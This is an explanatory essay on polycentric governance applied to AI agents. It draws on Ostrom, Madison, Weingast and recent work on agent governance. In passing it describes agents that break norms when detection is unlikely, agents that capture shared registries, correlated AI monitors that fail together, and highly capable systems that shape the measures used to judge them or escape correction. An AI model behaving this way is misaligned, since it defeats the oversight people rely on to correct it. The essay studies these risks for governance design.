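# Polycentric governance of AI among human and artificial participants: institutional design and stability

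## What polycentric governance is, and what it means for an AI system to take part

Polycentric governance is governance by several centres of authority that are formally independent, overlap in what and whom they govern, and take account of one another under some shared rules. A centre is any body that can make and enforce some decisions on its own authority, such as a town council, a court, a water district or a firm that runs a marketplace. In monocentric governance, the opposite, one centre has the final say on everything. Political scientists developed the idea of polycentric governance for American cities in the 1960s, and later writers applied it to markets, courts, federations and the management of natural resources. AI entered the discussion much later, when organisations began to deploy agents. These are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps,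 and they may encounter agents that belong to others as they work. Whether a polycentric order can last with such participants depends partly on what counts as polycentric and partly on what it would mean for a machine to take part.

### The definition of 1961

The term came into the study of government through an essay on city regions. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote against reformers who saw duplication and chaos in the many cities, counties and special districts of an American metropolis and wanted to merge them into one large government, which the essay calls "Gargantua". They proposed to regard the metropolis as a polycentric political system, with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They thought the facts of each case would settle whether these centres work as a system, and they looked for three signs: the centres take each other into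 account when they compete, they enter into contracts and joint undertakings, and they have somewhere to take their conflicts.

The wording of that last element has changed. McGinnis (2015), in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, quotes the original, in which the centres have recourse to "central mechanisms". In the version that Ostrom (1991) reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, the phrase is "mediating mechanisms". The difference matters because independent centres need someone to settle their disputes, and whoever settles them has some power over all the centres. In southern California, the essay's main case, the state courts settled disputes among cities that pumped water from the same underground basins.

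Eleven years later Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the role of rules. To address this, he drew on the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described a polycentric order as one in which many elements act independently but adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom also distinguished polycentric from monocentric government by how legal powers are distributed. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure makes, enforces and alters the law, and has an ultimate monopoly over legitimate force. In a polycentric system, many offices have limited and relatively autonomous shares of those powers, and none has that monopoly. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include both elements, describing many decision centres with limited and autonomous prerogatives under an overarching set of rules.

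This distinguishes polycentric governance from decentralisation, fragmentation and mere plurality. Under decentralisation, a central authority delegates power and can take it back, as when a ministry closes regional offices it opened, whereas the centres of a polycentric order hold authority in their own right. In a fragmented system, the centres ignore one another. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, place polycentric governance at one end of a spectrum and a fragmented, uncoordinated "mess" at the other. To decide where a case lies, they think an observer has to ask many questions, including what each centre does, where the centres overlap, and whether one can stand in for another that fails. Plurality means only that there are many independent units. McGinnis calls their number the system's multiplicity and treats it as just one ingredient of polycentric governance. The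 units must also share some people, resources or institutions, and draw on a common stock of laws, norms and understandings.

### Levels of rules and types of jurisdiction

The school of institutional analysis that grew up around Vincent Ostrom and the political economist Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague at Indiana University, distinguishes three layers in the "general system of rules". Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct, such as who may use which machine in an apartment building's laundry room and until what hour. Collective-choice rules govern how the residents' committee makes operational rules, for instance by majority vote after a week's notice. Constitutional rules settle who sits on the committee and who may change the building's statutes. A tenant who does laundry after hours breaks an operational rule, while a chairman who sets the hours alone breaks a collective-choice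 rule, even if the hours are sensible.

The upper levels matter most for deciding whether an order is really polycentric. If the landlord can abolish the committee whenever he likes, the residents' authority depends on his permission, however freely they use it. One of Elinor Ostrom's design principles for long-lasting commons accordingly concerns users' right to help change the operational rules. An AI system could take part at any of the three levels. It might book the machines, draft the timetable the committee votes on, or (so far only in theory) vote on the statutes. The consequences of a mistake or an abuse grow at each level.

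A second distinction concerns the shape of the centres. *Multilevel governance* (Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, 2020) defines authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate, and describes how it has moved over seventy years from central states up to international institutions and down to regions and localities. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) distinguishes two forms that authority divided in this way can take, Type I and Type II. Type I consists of general-purpose governments at a small number of levels. Each government bundles many functions, often with its own court system and representative institutions, and each citizen lives inside one nested set of governments, with exactly one relevant government at each level. Type II consists of bodies with a single task, such as monitoring the water of one river or choosing a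 software standard. Their memberships overlap, there is no limit to the number of levels, and they are created and dissolved as the need for them changes.

Public transport around San Francisco in the late 1970s was of the second type. Seven overlapping jurisdictions ran or supervised the buses and trains, including four special districts, a body for the Golden Gate Bridge and a regional commission that reviewed budgets and coordinated long-term plans. Donald Chisholm, who studied the arrangement in detail, thought it worked well, according to Hooghe and Marks.

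Multi-level governance is not necessarily polycentric, because the top level may keep the final say. Type II governance is closer to the 1961 description of polycentricity, but a federation of Type I governments also qualifies if each tier's powers are secure against the others. Ostrom himself found his solution to the problem of polycentric government in the federalism of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. The registries, payment schemes and technical standards now developing around AI agents are mostly Type II, which makes them flexible but not permanent.

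### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system could participate in governance in four distinct roles. As a tool, it produces something that a person or organisation uses or reviews. As a delegate, it acts within a mandate from a human principal (the person or organisation that answers for it) and can spend the principal's money or make commitments in the principal's name. As a monitor or office-holder, it performs a function of the institution itself, checking compliance or allocating something among the parties, and so owes its duty to the rules more than to any one party. As a member, it would have claims of its own, which would count even if no human shared them.

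The first two exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes deployment in mid-2026 based on talks with a selection of firms. Firms mainly used agents internally for work that people could review or software could check, such as coding, or put tightly restricted agents in front of customers to answer queries or turn documents into structured data. Systems in which several agents coordinate by design were rare. The talks were not a census, but they suggest that most agents inside organisations were still close to the tool end.

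Delegates with more room to act have appeared mainly in consumer use. People used OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, to check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web. In the same month, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, where holders of certain bank cards can authorise an AI agent to complete purchases. In this modest piece of institutional design, the agent acts under the cardholder's mandate, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can each recognise that the agent, not the cardholder, carried out the transaction.

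The third role exists in part. Software that screens payments or other programs' output is common, but its findings usually have force because a person or firm backs them. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but the title alone does not give it independent authority to decide. An AI office-holder whose rulings bind the parties on its own authority is still essentially a proposal.

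An AI system could also take part as a member with claims of its own. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent, and they state that they use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe agents' patterns of behaviour, without implying moral agency. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents share an environment and keep a persistent memory, the agents built a public repository through which outside agents could contact them, and entered themselves in registries of agents. They behaved somewhat like members of a community, although nobody had given them a claim that another participant was bound to respect.

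The number of agents also does not show how many centres there are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about ninety agents for each principal. An operator can also start many copies from a single specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw then recurs identically across the whole population. Blomquist and Schröder, writing about human institutions, saw little reason for people to create and maintain identical centres, and assumed that the centres of a polycentric order differ. With AI agents, identical copies are easier to make than varied ones. Agents' decisions are correlated when they coincide because the agents share a model, training data or an operator, and a thousand agents whose decisions are correlated may amount to a single centre.

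### Three tiers of governance for agents

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets the rules and can enforce them throughout, as when a firm runs its own chain of agents to process claims. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party. Each organisation can govern only its own agents. In the third tier, the open environment, no central body governs, and it is prudent to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of its technical capability.

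In this scheme, polycentric governance is a voluntary option within the third tier. An organisation that operates in the open can either restrict its agents to narrow tasks or let them act broadly and have them join in shared standards. To join, the agents must be able to connect to common infrastructure such as an identity registry, discover other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that those agents do follow them.

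This notion is less demanding than Ostrom's, because Reid and colleagues require only that multiple independent authorities operate within a single domain. They list among the open tier's risks that nobody has the standing to require identities or enforce a shutdown across deployments, and they judge the existing infrastructure largely immature. The 1972 definition also requires enforceable general rules, so much of the open tier has multiple authorities but is not yet polycentric in that sense. The federated tier often comes closer, because several organisations keep authority over their own agents under shared rules. Whether it is polycentric also depends on who can change those rules. A marketplace whose owner can rewrite the terms alone is monocentric at the constitutional level, however many firms trade on it.

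### Constraint, representation and stability

Reciprocal constraint is an arrangement in which centres can penalise any other centre that oversteps its authority. Ostrom's case for such limits starts from the premise that laws do not enforce themselves. Some people must therefore have the power to sanction others, and every political system is unequal to that extent. A polycentric system is supposed to limit this inequality by making those who rule subject to the law as well.

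The 1961 essay describes how Los Angeles built the first major aqueduct into its region and used the water to make adjoining areas join the city, which ended their separate political existence. This caused enough resentment to block any new development that lacked consent. To bring in water from the Colorado River, Los Angeles had to work through a coalition of cities and a new joint water district. The smaller places could withhold agreement even though they could not match the city's engineering. Ostrom and colleagues observe more generally that when independent agencies negotiate, each can veto terms it cannot accept.

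AI agents have transient identities, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability, the usual deterrents for employees, do not apply to them. Penalties therefore have to fall on the agent's principal or restrict the agent's permissions and access. If nobody can trace the principal, only the restrictions remain.

Procedural representation means having a guaranteed part in making and contesting decisions, through notice, a hearing, reasons, an appeal, a vote or a veto. It is needed whenever the people a decision affects are not the same as the people the decision-makers take into account. Ostrom and colleagues give the example of a city that discharges its sewage downstream of its own boundaries, where the people affected may have no say. They also saw the opposite problem, that the whole electorate of a city of three million is poorly suited to planning a neighbourhood playground.

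Participants can have representation without any means of constraint, as when a downstream town has a right to a hearing but no remedy. They can also exert constraint without representation. Small cities that bought police patrols and other services from Los Angeles County could put pressure on the county even if they had no say in how it ran those services, because each city could produce its own instead. This second route is exit, which means leaving one centre for another or for independence. An AI delegate normally occupies its principal's place in the procedure. An AI member would need its own place, and somebody would first have to decide whether copies of the same system count as one member or many.

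Stability can mean at least three things: that the rules persist, that the division of authority persists so that no centre absorbs the powers of the rest, or that the order recovers after a shock, such as the failure of a centre or a sudden change in what one participant can do. Hooghe and Marks show how the first two can diverge. Type I jurisdictions usually last for decades, while responsibilities shift between the levels. A constitution could likewise survive word for word while one centre came to make the real decisions. Conversely, Type II bodies may dissolve one after another and leave authority as dispersed as before.

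Recovery often depends on redundancy. Blomquist and Schröder cite Martin Landau's argument that back-up systems make complex structures less fragile, but they treat it as an empirical question whether the overlap in a particular case does more good than harm. A back-up helps only if it does not fail together with what it replaces, so ten AI monitors built on the same model may add very little.

None of the three meanings implies that a polycentric order is good. Ostrom and colleagues declined to prefer polycentric government to a single jurisdiction before seeing the facts. A commentator at UC Davis likewise objects to automatically assuming that polycentric systems are good, and wants scholars to work out which structures succeed in which contexts. The 1961 essay describes a durable arrangement with an obvious fault. Local agencies that feared losing their autonomy to the state government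 had a strong incentive to settle their differences among themselves. They tended to negotiate in secret and suppress information about their disagreements, which helped officials keep their independence but left citizens less informed.

Reid and colleagues describe a counterpart among AI agents, which they call substrate capture. A few agents gain outsized influence over the registries, marketplaces or reputation systems that all the others rely on, and that influence brings them more influence and is hard to correct. Reid and colleagues regard this as theoretically grounded but not yet observed at scale. Possible remedies they mention include limiting what an agent can accumulate and resetting the infrastructure. These are easier to apply to a reputation score recorded in a registry than to prices or habits that have spread through a whole population.

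## Theory: how several centres keep one another within limits

A limit on power, such as a cap on how much influence one participant may accumulate, works only if others are able and willing to enforce it. James Madison gave the classic account of how to arrange this in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States constitution.

### Means and motives

Madison relied on the internal structure of the government to keep its branches apart, having given up on external provisions. This structure should give the people who run each branch the constitutional means, such as a veto, and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. The motive comes from tying officials' interests to the rights of their office, so that a president who defends the powers of the presidency also defends his own standing.

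Each branch must also be independent of the others. Madison wanted the members of one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and he thought that judges who depended on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because the post demands special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon removes any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. The same test is useful for an AI monitor. If the company being monitored chooses the monitor, pays its supplier and can switch it off, the supplier has little motive to resist the company and the monitor has no means of doing so.

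In a federation, the people first divide power between two levels of government, and each level then divides its share among branches. Madison called the result a "double security", since the governments check each other and each also checks itself.

Madison did not think that every branch could defend itself equally well. The legislature is the strongest branch of a republic, so he proposed to split it into two chambers with different modes of election and to strengthen the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right defence for the executive, which might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He suggested giving the weaker chamber some reason to support the executive's rights. This remedy assumes that weaker parties can make up the difference in strength by forming an alliance, which may not be true of people facing far more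 capable AI systems.

Vetoes can also cause deadlock. If five centres must all agree, and each independently approves a sound proposal nine times in ten, the proposal passes about 59 per cent of the time. With ten centres, that falls to about 35 per cent. Americans already knew of this problem when Madison wrote. The Articles of Confederation, their first constitution, required every state's consent to an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block a federal import duty.

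The usual way to prevent deadlock is to limit vetoes. A constitution can reserve them for changes in the division of authority and leave everyday matters to a majority, or it can let a large majority override them. The veto is meant to cause deadlock when a proposal would move power from one centre to another. Deadlock is most dangerous when delay itself does harm, as when a faulty AI agent keeps making payments. Any one centre could then have the right to suspend the agent briefly, while a permanent ban would need wider agreement.

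### A ruler, two groups and a public line

Madison's argument leaves open why anyone should resist an encroachment on somebody else. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) addresses this question with a game-theoretic model. Weingast argues that limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that every participant has reason to keep them, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer. An official who expects to gain from a breach will commit it whatever the constitution provides. Citizens therefore have to deter breaches, which Weingast treats as a problem of coordination among them.

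The game has one ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups, wrong both, or wrong one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists bears a loss whether or not the resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups take part.

Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. When the ruler successfully wrongs a group, the group loses 6 and the ruler gains 3, because the seizure destroys half of what the ruler takes. If the ruler wrongs only one group, the other group receives 1 of the 3.

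Suppose the ruler wrongs both groups. Each would save 6 if they resisted together, so each wants to resist if it expects the other to. A group that resists alone loses the 6 anyway and is worse off for having resisted, so each prefers to submit if it expects the other to submit. Joint resistance and joint submission are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other.

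Now suppose the ruler wrongs only group A and gives group B a share. Helping A resist would harm B, which would also lose its share, worth 1. If the game is played once, a self-interested B submits, and A, foreseeing this, submits too. Leaving aside randomised strategies, the single-round game has three equilibria: the ruler wrongs both groups, only A, or only B. The total payoff would be largest if the ruler respected both groups, but that is not an equilibrium.

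Weingast relies on repeated interaction to make cooperation between the groups possible. If the ruler tossed a coin each round to choose the victim, each group would gain 1 half the time and lose 6 half the time, an average loss of 2.5 a round. B would then have good reason to defend A today in return for A's help tomorrow.

Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also respond to past behaviour, leaving B alone while it stays quiet and making it the next victim as soon as it resists. B then risks losing a steady benefit by defending A, and A may not defend B in return. In their experiment, leaders did target favoured players who had resisted, and with repetition alone, leaders still chose to divide and conquer at least half the time. Favoured players resisted more often when the leader could not see who had resisted before, and non-binding messages between the two players also helped.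 This suggests that weaker centres should be able to consult privately and perhaps vote on sanctions in secret.

Groups that are willing to defend each other still have to agree on when to do so. The ruler's acts affect them differently, and one group may see an outrage where another sees sensible policy. Weingast thinks that groups have difficulty overcoming such differences without some common device. A constitution or a pact between leaders can help by drawing a public line between permitted and forbidden acts. When the ruler crosses it, each group sees the breach and knows that the others have seen it too. In a registry of AI agents, a rule requiring the operator to give two weeks' notice of any change of terms would serve this purpose better than a ban on "undue influence", because every user could tell on the same day that the operator had broken the rule.

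Dragu and Polborn apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows the gist of human rights law, and knows that everyone else knows it, an administrator can better judge whether colleagues will also refuse an unlawful order.

Groups that a government favours do sometimes oppose it when it oversteps its limits. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast describes the American election of 1800, when enough supporters of the governing Federalists agreed with their opponent Thomas Jefferson that the party was abusing its powers, and voted President John Adams out. The content of the law may also matter. *The logic of commitment* argues that the rule of law is easier to sustain when the law treats people equally. In the game, a law that exempts B gives B the kind of benefit that persuades it not to object.

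### Collusion among the centres

A publicly known limit does not stop centres from colluding. Madison hoped for so many different interests and sects that a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose. But the same diversity makes it harder for groups to unite against a ruler, which Weingast's solution requires them to do. A clear limit makes this easier, because groups with little else in common can still agree that a particular act is not allowed. The diversity must also be real, so more copies of one AI model would not add to it.

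More troublingly, centres may respect one another's limits in ways that harm people outside the bargain. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes the "balance rule" between free and slave states, which gave the South a veto in national politics and so assured it that the national government would not harm slavery. Most Northerners avoided attacks on slavery that would have hurt their own interests and could not succeed. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved the rule, but attempts to reach another in 1861 failed. Mittal and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) concludes that, apart from slavery, American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. For decades the limits protected the parties to the bargain roughly as the theory predicts, but harmed enslaved people, who had no part in it.

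### Why a strong centre might accept limits

A powerful centre may benefit from limits on itself. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) observe that the same rules have very different economic effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise them. A king may sincerely promise to repay a loan, but if he can also cancel the debt, lenders will charge him for the risk or refuse to lend.

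A ruler can try to reassure people that he will keep his agreements by building a record of good behaviour, or he can submit to rules that leave him no leeway. North and Weingast found that the first method had rarely worked, because the need for money eventually drove rulers to break their agreements. They used the second to explain the changes in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained a central role alongside the Crown and the judiciary became independent of the Crown.

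Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can recruit supporters more easily if they form a court that could bring him down. People who help someone win power need to believe that he will reward them afterwards, and a leader who answers to nobody can promise this less credibly.

Rulers who place limits on themselves may later try to remove them. Beach describes the credibility of self-imposed constraints as perhaps the central question in the literature that followed North and Weingast. According to the theory, such a limit is credible only if somebody else can now punish its removal. For example, the owner of a marketplace for AI agents who only publishes a promise to keep the terms stable is relying on reputation. If the owner also gives traders a contractual right that a court will enforce, the promise is worth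 more to them, and they have more reason to invest in the marketplace.

### How large a penalty has to be

A simple calculation, with invented numbers that come from no published study, shows what deterrence requires. Suppose that a centre gains g once by overstepping its authority. With probability p, the others respond, and the centre then loses cooperation worth c in every later period. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the centre values a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. Its expected loss is

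p·c·(d + d² + d³ + …) = p·c·d/(1 − d),

and the threat deters it if this is at least g. Rearranged, the condition is that d must be at least g/(g + p·c).

With g = 3 and c = 1, if the others always respond (p = 1), they deter any centre whose d is at least 0.75. If they respond only half the time (p = 0.5), d must be at least about 0.86. Halving the chance of a response has the same effect as halving the penalty.

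Weingast's coordination problem affects p, because the others have to notice the act, agree that it is a breach and respond. If two of them must respond, and each does so independently with probability 0.7, p is only 0.49. The term c depends on how much the centre needs the others, including whether they can leave it, and d falls if the centre is impatient or may not exist for long. For an AI agent that its operator deletes after one task, d is close to zero, so the threat has to be aimed at the operator.

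Penalties may also work on agents that do not plan ahead. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, models AI agents inside firms as subject to selection for predictive accuracy and profit, and treats rules like those Elinor Ostrom studied as ways to promote cooperation by changing payoffs. If firms stop copying agents that incur penalties, the penalised behaviour should become rarer. Harré also notes that competition within a group can favour selfish strategies, so the penalty has to outweigh what an agent gains at the expense of others in its group.

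Retaliation may escalate if the accused centre denies the breach and punishes its accusers in turn, and cooperation may collapse within a few rounds. This is a serious objection to the threat above, in which cooperation never resumes, but penalties often need not last so long. If d is 0.9 and the others are certain to respond, withdrawing cooperation for four periods is enough to offset the gain of 3. If they respond only half the time, it takes eleven periods. Better detection therefore allows shorter penalties, and a temporary penalty leaves the centre with a reason to return to the rules. It also helps if both sides accept a third party's judgment on whether a breach occurred.

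### Federations and imperfect safeguards

In a federation, the national government may overwhelm the states, and the states may undermine the federation by failing to do their share. Earlier scholars studied these two dilemmas separately, but de Figueiredo and Weingast, in their work on self-enforcing federalism, try to solve them together. This is difficult because a national government strong enough to punish states that shirk may also be strong enough to exploit them. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, finds a similar difficulty among elites, who have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks.

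The Articles of Confederation left too much power with the states. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe a national government that had no reliable revenue of its own and found it virtually impossible to enforce federal measures. States had good reason to shirk their obligations. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's solution, the national government can punish individual states, and the states can act jointly against the national government. The constitution sets a public limit on the national government so that the states know when to act together.

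The political scientist Jenna Bednar doubted that any single safeguard could keep governments within their limits. In *The Robust Federation* (2009), she considered retaliation between governments, the division of power within the national government, political parties, courts and voters. Each is imperfect. Retaliation, for example, is damaging and blunt, and courts depend on others to obey their rulings. Bednar therefore wanted a combination of safeguards that covers every kind of breach, with mild responses to small breaches, severe ones in reserve, and enough overlap that one safeguard can make up for another's failure.

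In the invented example above, three safeguards that each independently catch half of all breaches together catch 87.5 per cent. This lowers the discount factor needed for deterrence from about 0.86 to about 0.77. The gain from redundancy is smaller if the safeguards tend to fail together, as monitors built on the same AI model might. Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each safeguard independently objects to 5 per cent of lawful acts, about 14 per cent of lawful acts meet at least one objection. These false alarms are a reason to begin with mild responses, such as a request for an explanation.

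Self-enforcing constitutions are hard to achieve. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only sixteen years. They argue that for democracy to survive, every party with the power to disrupt it needs an incentive not to, including an incumbent who has just lost an election. One difficulty is that politics may put too much at stake. In explaining the first of Weingast and Mittal's proposed conditions for stability, Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* says that people will often support action outside the constitution to protect themselves when a government threatens their assets and well-being.

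### Legal order without a central enforcer

The deterrence calculation assumes that others will carry out the penalty, although punishing someone is also a burden on those who do it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) address this problem in a theory of how legal order can arise without a central enforcer. They separate two functions that modern states usually combine. A classification institution decides which acts deserve punishment, and ordinary members of the group carry out the punishment, which may be criticism, refusal to trade or exclusion from the group. Merchants enforce contract law in this sense when they stop dealing with a firm with a reputation for breaking contracts, even if none of them was a victim.

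Such an order has to give people a reason to punish and lead them to punish the same acts. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people take part in punishment partly to signal that they still support the order, which might collapse if enough of them seemed to have given up on it. This explanation does not require an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, although people may have one. How much each motive contributes is an open question.

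To punish the same acts, people need a common classification of those acts and must be willing to support it. Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that the institution must have, including stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. Legal philosophers regard much the same features as part of the rule of law. In this theory they are needed for a practical reason, since someone who expects the institution always to rule against her gains little by helping to enforce its decisions. A modern state also depends to some extent on people's willingness to support it, since its commands have little effect if the police will not make arrests and officials will not obey the courts.

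The requirement of a single classification can be compatible with polycentric governance, in which several centres may judge the same act. Under the theory, groups can have their own classification institutions as long as other institutions settle the boundaries between them. Overlapping centres can then disagree about many things if they agree on who decides which question. The American constitution, for instance, lets a religious community shun members who dress immodestly, but does not let it physically abuse children.

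### AI agents that recognise and enforce norms

The theory assumes only that members pursue their own goals rationally, so in principle it can apply to AI agents. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell draw this conclusion in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026) and worry about what will happen as agents replace people in ordinary transactions. If human buyers avoid suppliers who ignore court orders but the AI agents that replace them do not, suppliers have less reason to obey the courts. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want agents both to follow norms and to help enforce them.

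They give the example of an agent that chooses among thousands of suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Many people on social media accuse another supplier of not paying taxes, or perhaps a lower court has found against it. The retailer's instructions about price and quality do not settle what the agent should do, and no instructions could cover every such case. Norms also change after developers have trained the agent.

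The agent therefore needs what Hadfield in 2025 called normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them, and adjust. In the formal definition by Hadfield and colleagues, a classification scheme marks each action in each situation as permissible or not, and a sanctioning scheme specifies how others respond to violations. The agent starts out uncertain about both schemes and updates its beliefs from feedback. It is competent to within ε if, across a range of such environments, it performs within ε of an agent that knows both schemes from the start.

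An agent that is competent in this sense may still behave badly. It may become good at estimating p in the deterrence calculation, and break a norm whenever p is low enough. Hadfield and colleagues therefore define normative compliance separately, by counting the sanctionable acts an agent commits, punished or not, beyond those it would commit under the equilibrium policy. They want agents to be both competent and compliant, but an agent that complies when nobody is watching needs some motive beyond the fear of penalties.

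They also propose new institutions that agents could consult. Certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could certify that an agent meets certain standards and revoke the certificate if it does not. "Model Specification Institutions" would convene citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries to write standards, publish examples and answer questions from agents during their work. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine the membership of these institutions. For example, a retailers' association could set one up to help its members' agents resist political pressure, and individual retailers could decide whether to join.

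Collective enforcement by agents could be dangerous if an accusation is false. Thousands of agents might drop an innocent supplier within minutes, and if they share a model, few may hesitate. A partial remedy is to make them wait for an authoritative finding, such as a court order whose existence they can check. But a single institution that supplied these findings to every agent would be extremely powerful, and one mistake or abuse would spread to all of them. Several institutions with separate jurisdictions and a route of appeal would reduce this risk. Hadfield and colleagues offer a research agenda and report no trial of these institutions, so it is unknown whether agents would use them reliably or whether people would accept the results.

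## Theory: mutual limits when some participants are far more capable

Merchants who shun a cheat have power over him only if he needs their business. When one participant has far more knowledge, speed or power to act than the others (a capability asymmetry), it may be able to produce for itself what it used to get from them. That would reduce c, the value of the cooperation that the others can withdraw.

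In the invented deterrence example, suppose a centre gains 3 by breaking the rules, cooperation is worth 1 to it, and the others are certain to respond. The centre keeps to the rules if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If cooperation is worth only 0.25 to it, the discount factor must be at least 3/3.25, or about 0.92. A centre with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep to the rules in the first case and break them in the second, even though the others watch it just as closely and respond just as reliably. As the value of cooperation approaches zero, the required discount factor approaches 1 and the threat of a response loses its deterrent effect.

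A capability gap can change the other terms too. If the stronger participant stands to gain 6 instead of 3 from a breach, and conceals half of its breaches, the required discount factor rises to about 0.98. More monitors would make breaches harder to conceal, but they would not make the stronger participant depend on the others.

### Institutions that no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that governments and economies serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions rely on human work and thought. This reliance is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

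In this scenario, no AI system has to seek power. Firms and governments replace people in one function after another because the machines are cheaper or better, and organisations that refuse fall behind. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them educated and productive, but that reason weakens if its revenue comes from AI profits instead. Governments also need police, who might refuse an order, and officials, who apply the law with some discretion. AI systems could take over these jobs and make unrest easier to predict and suppress.

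The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which relies on oil revenue or similar income and can therefore give less attention to its citizens. The parallel is only partial, since rentier states still need human soldiers and officials.

Elections might continue while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than before but have little influence over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

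Having several centres may not prevent this. Citizens might hope to use the state to protect their economic position, but firms that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits to influence legislation and public opinion. The same pressure could then weaken several centres at once.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out organised resistance and conflict, which have often changed the course of a technology. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors empty a sound bank because of a rumour. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power may strike or press for new laws while they still have it.

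Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would succeed against pressure from several directions at once. Much therefore depends on whether people act while others still need their cooperation. Even then, workers who win a right by striking would need a lasting way to enforce it once strikes have little effect, such as human control over the electricity supply to data centres.

### Judging a more capable governor

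People who can still impose a penalty must also know when to impose it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens are supposed to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, recognise an abuse and assess a record. Rost proposes six dimensions for judging an AI system in a governing role and applies them to a hypothetical system far more capable than any human institution.

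| Dimension | Question | Type of failure in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Theory-requiring |
| Accountability | Can overseers obtain explanations and impose sanctions? | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Contingent, though open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Theory-requiring |
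| Subsidiarity | Does it deal only with what lower levels cannot handle? | Design-tractable |
| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Design-tractable |

Contingent failures depend on the present state of technology. If overseers cannot see how a model reached a decision, better methods of interpretation may solve the problem. Design-tractable failures might be fixed by a different institutional arrangement, such as using several systems instead of one, or having an independent body enforce the limits of a mandate. Theory-requiring failures are deeper because existing political theory has no account of what would solve them. If citizens have full access to a system's reasoning but no human can follow it, it is unclear what would count as justifying a decision to them.

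Rost imagines a fairly favourable case. The system has a limited mandate that must be renewed periodically, human institutions may override it, and it tries to do its job. It still fails structurally on all six dimensions except accountability and corrigibility.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. A landlord who could evict a tenant on a whim dominates her even if he never does, because her security depends on his goodwill. Likewise, an AI system might allocate a river's water fairly for decades and still dominate the farmers if nobody could overrule it. Participants therefore need to be able to constrain each other even when the stronger one behaves well.

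According to Rost, the strongest case for government by AI is that results matter more than control. This argument requires someone to judge the results independently. A sufficiently capable system could anticipate and influence the measures people use to evaluate it, or it might be the only participant able to tell whether those measures capture the right thing.

A large enough gap in capability can also make separate safeguards fail together. Even if a central bank explains its reasoning poorly, it may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. These checks work separately because legislators and their advisers can assess the bank's performance for themselves. If overseers cannot assess an AI system at all, they cannot interpret what it discloses, question it effectively or tell when to punish it.

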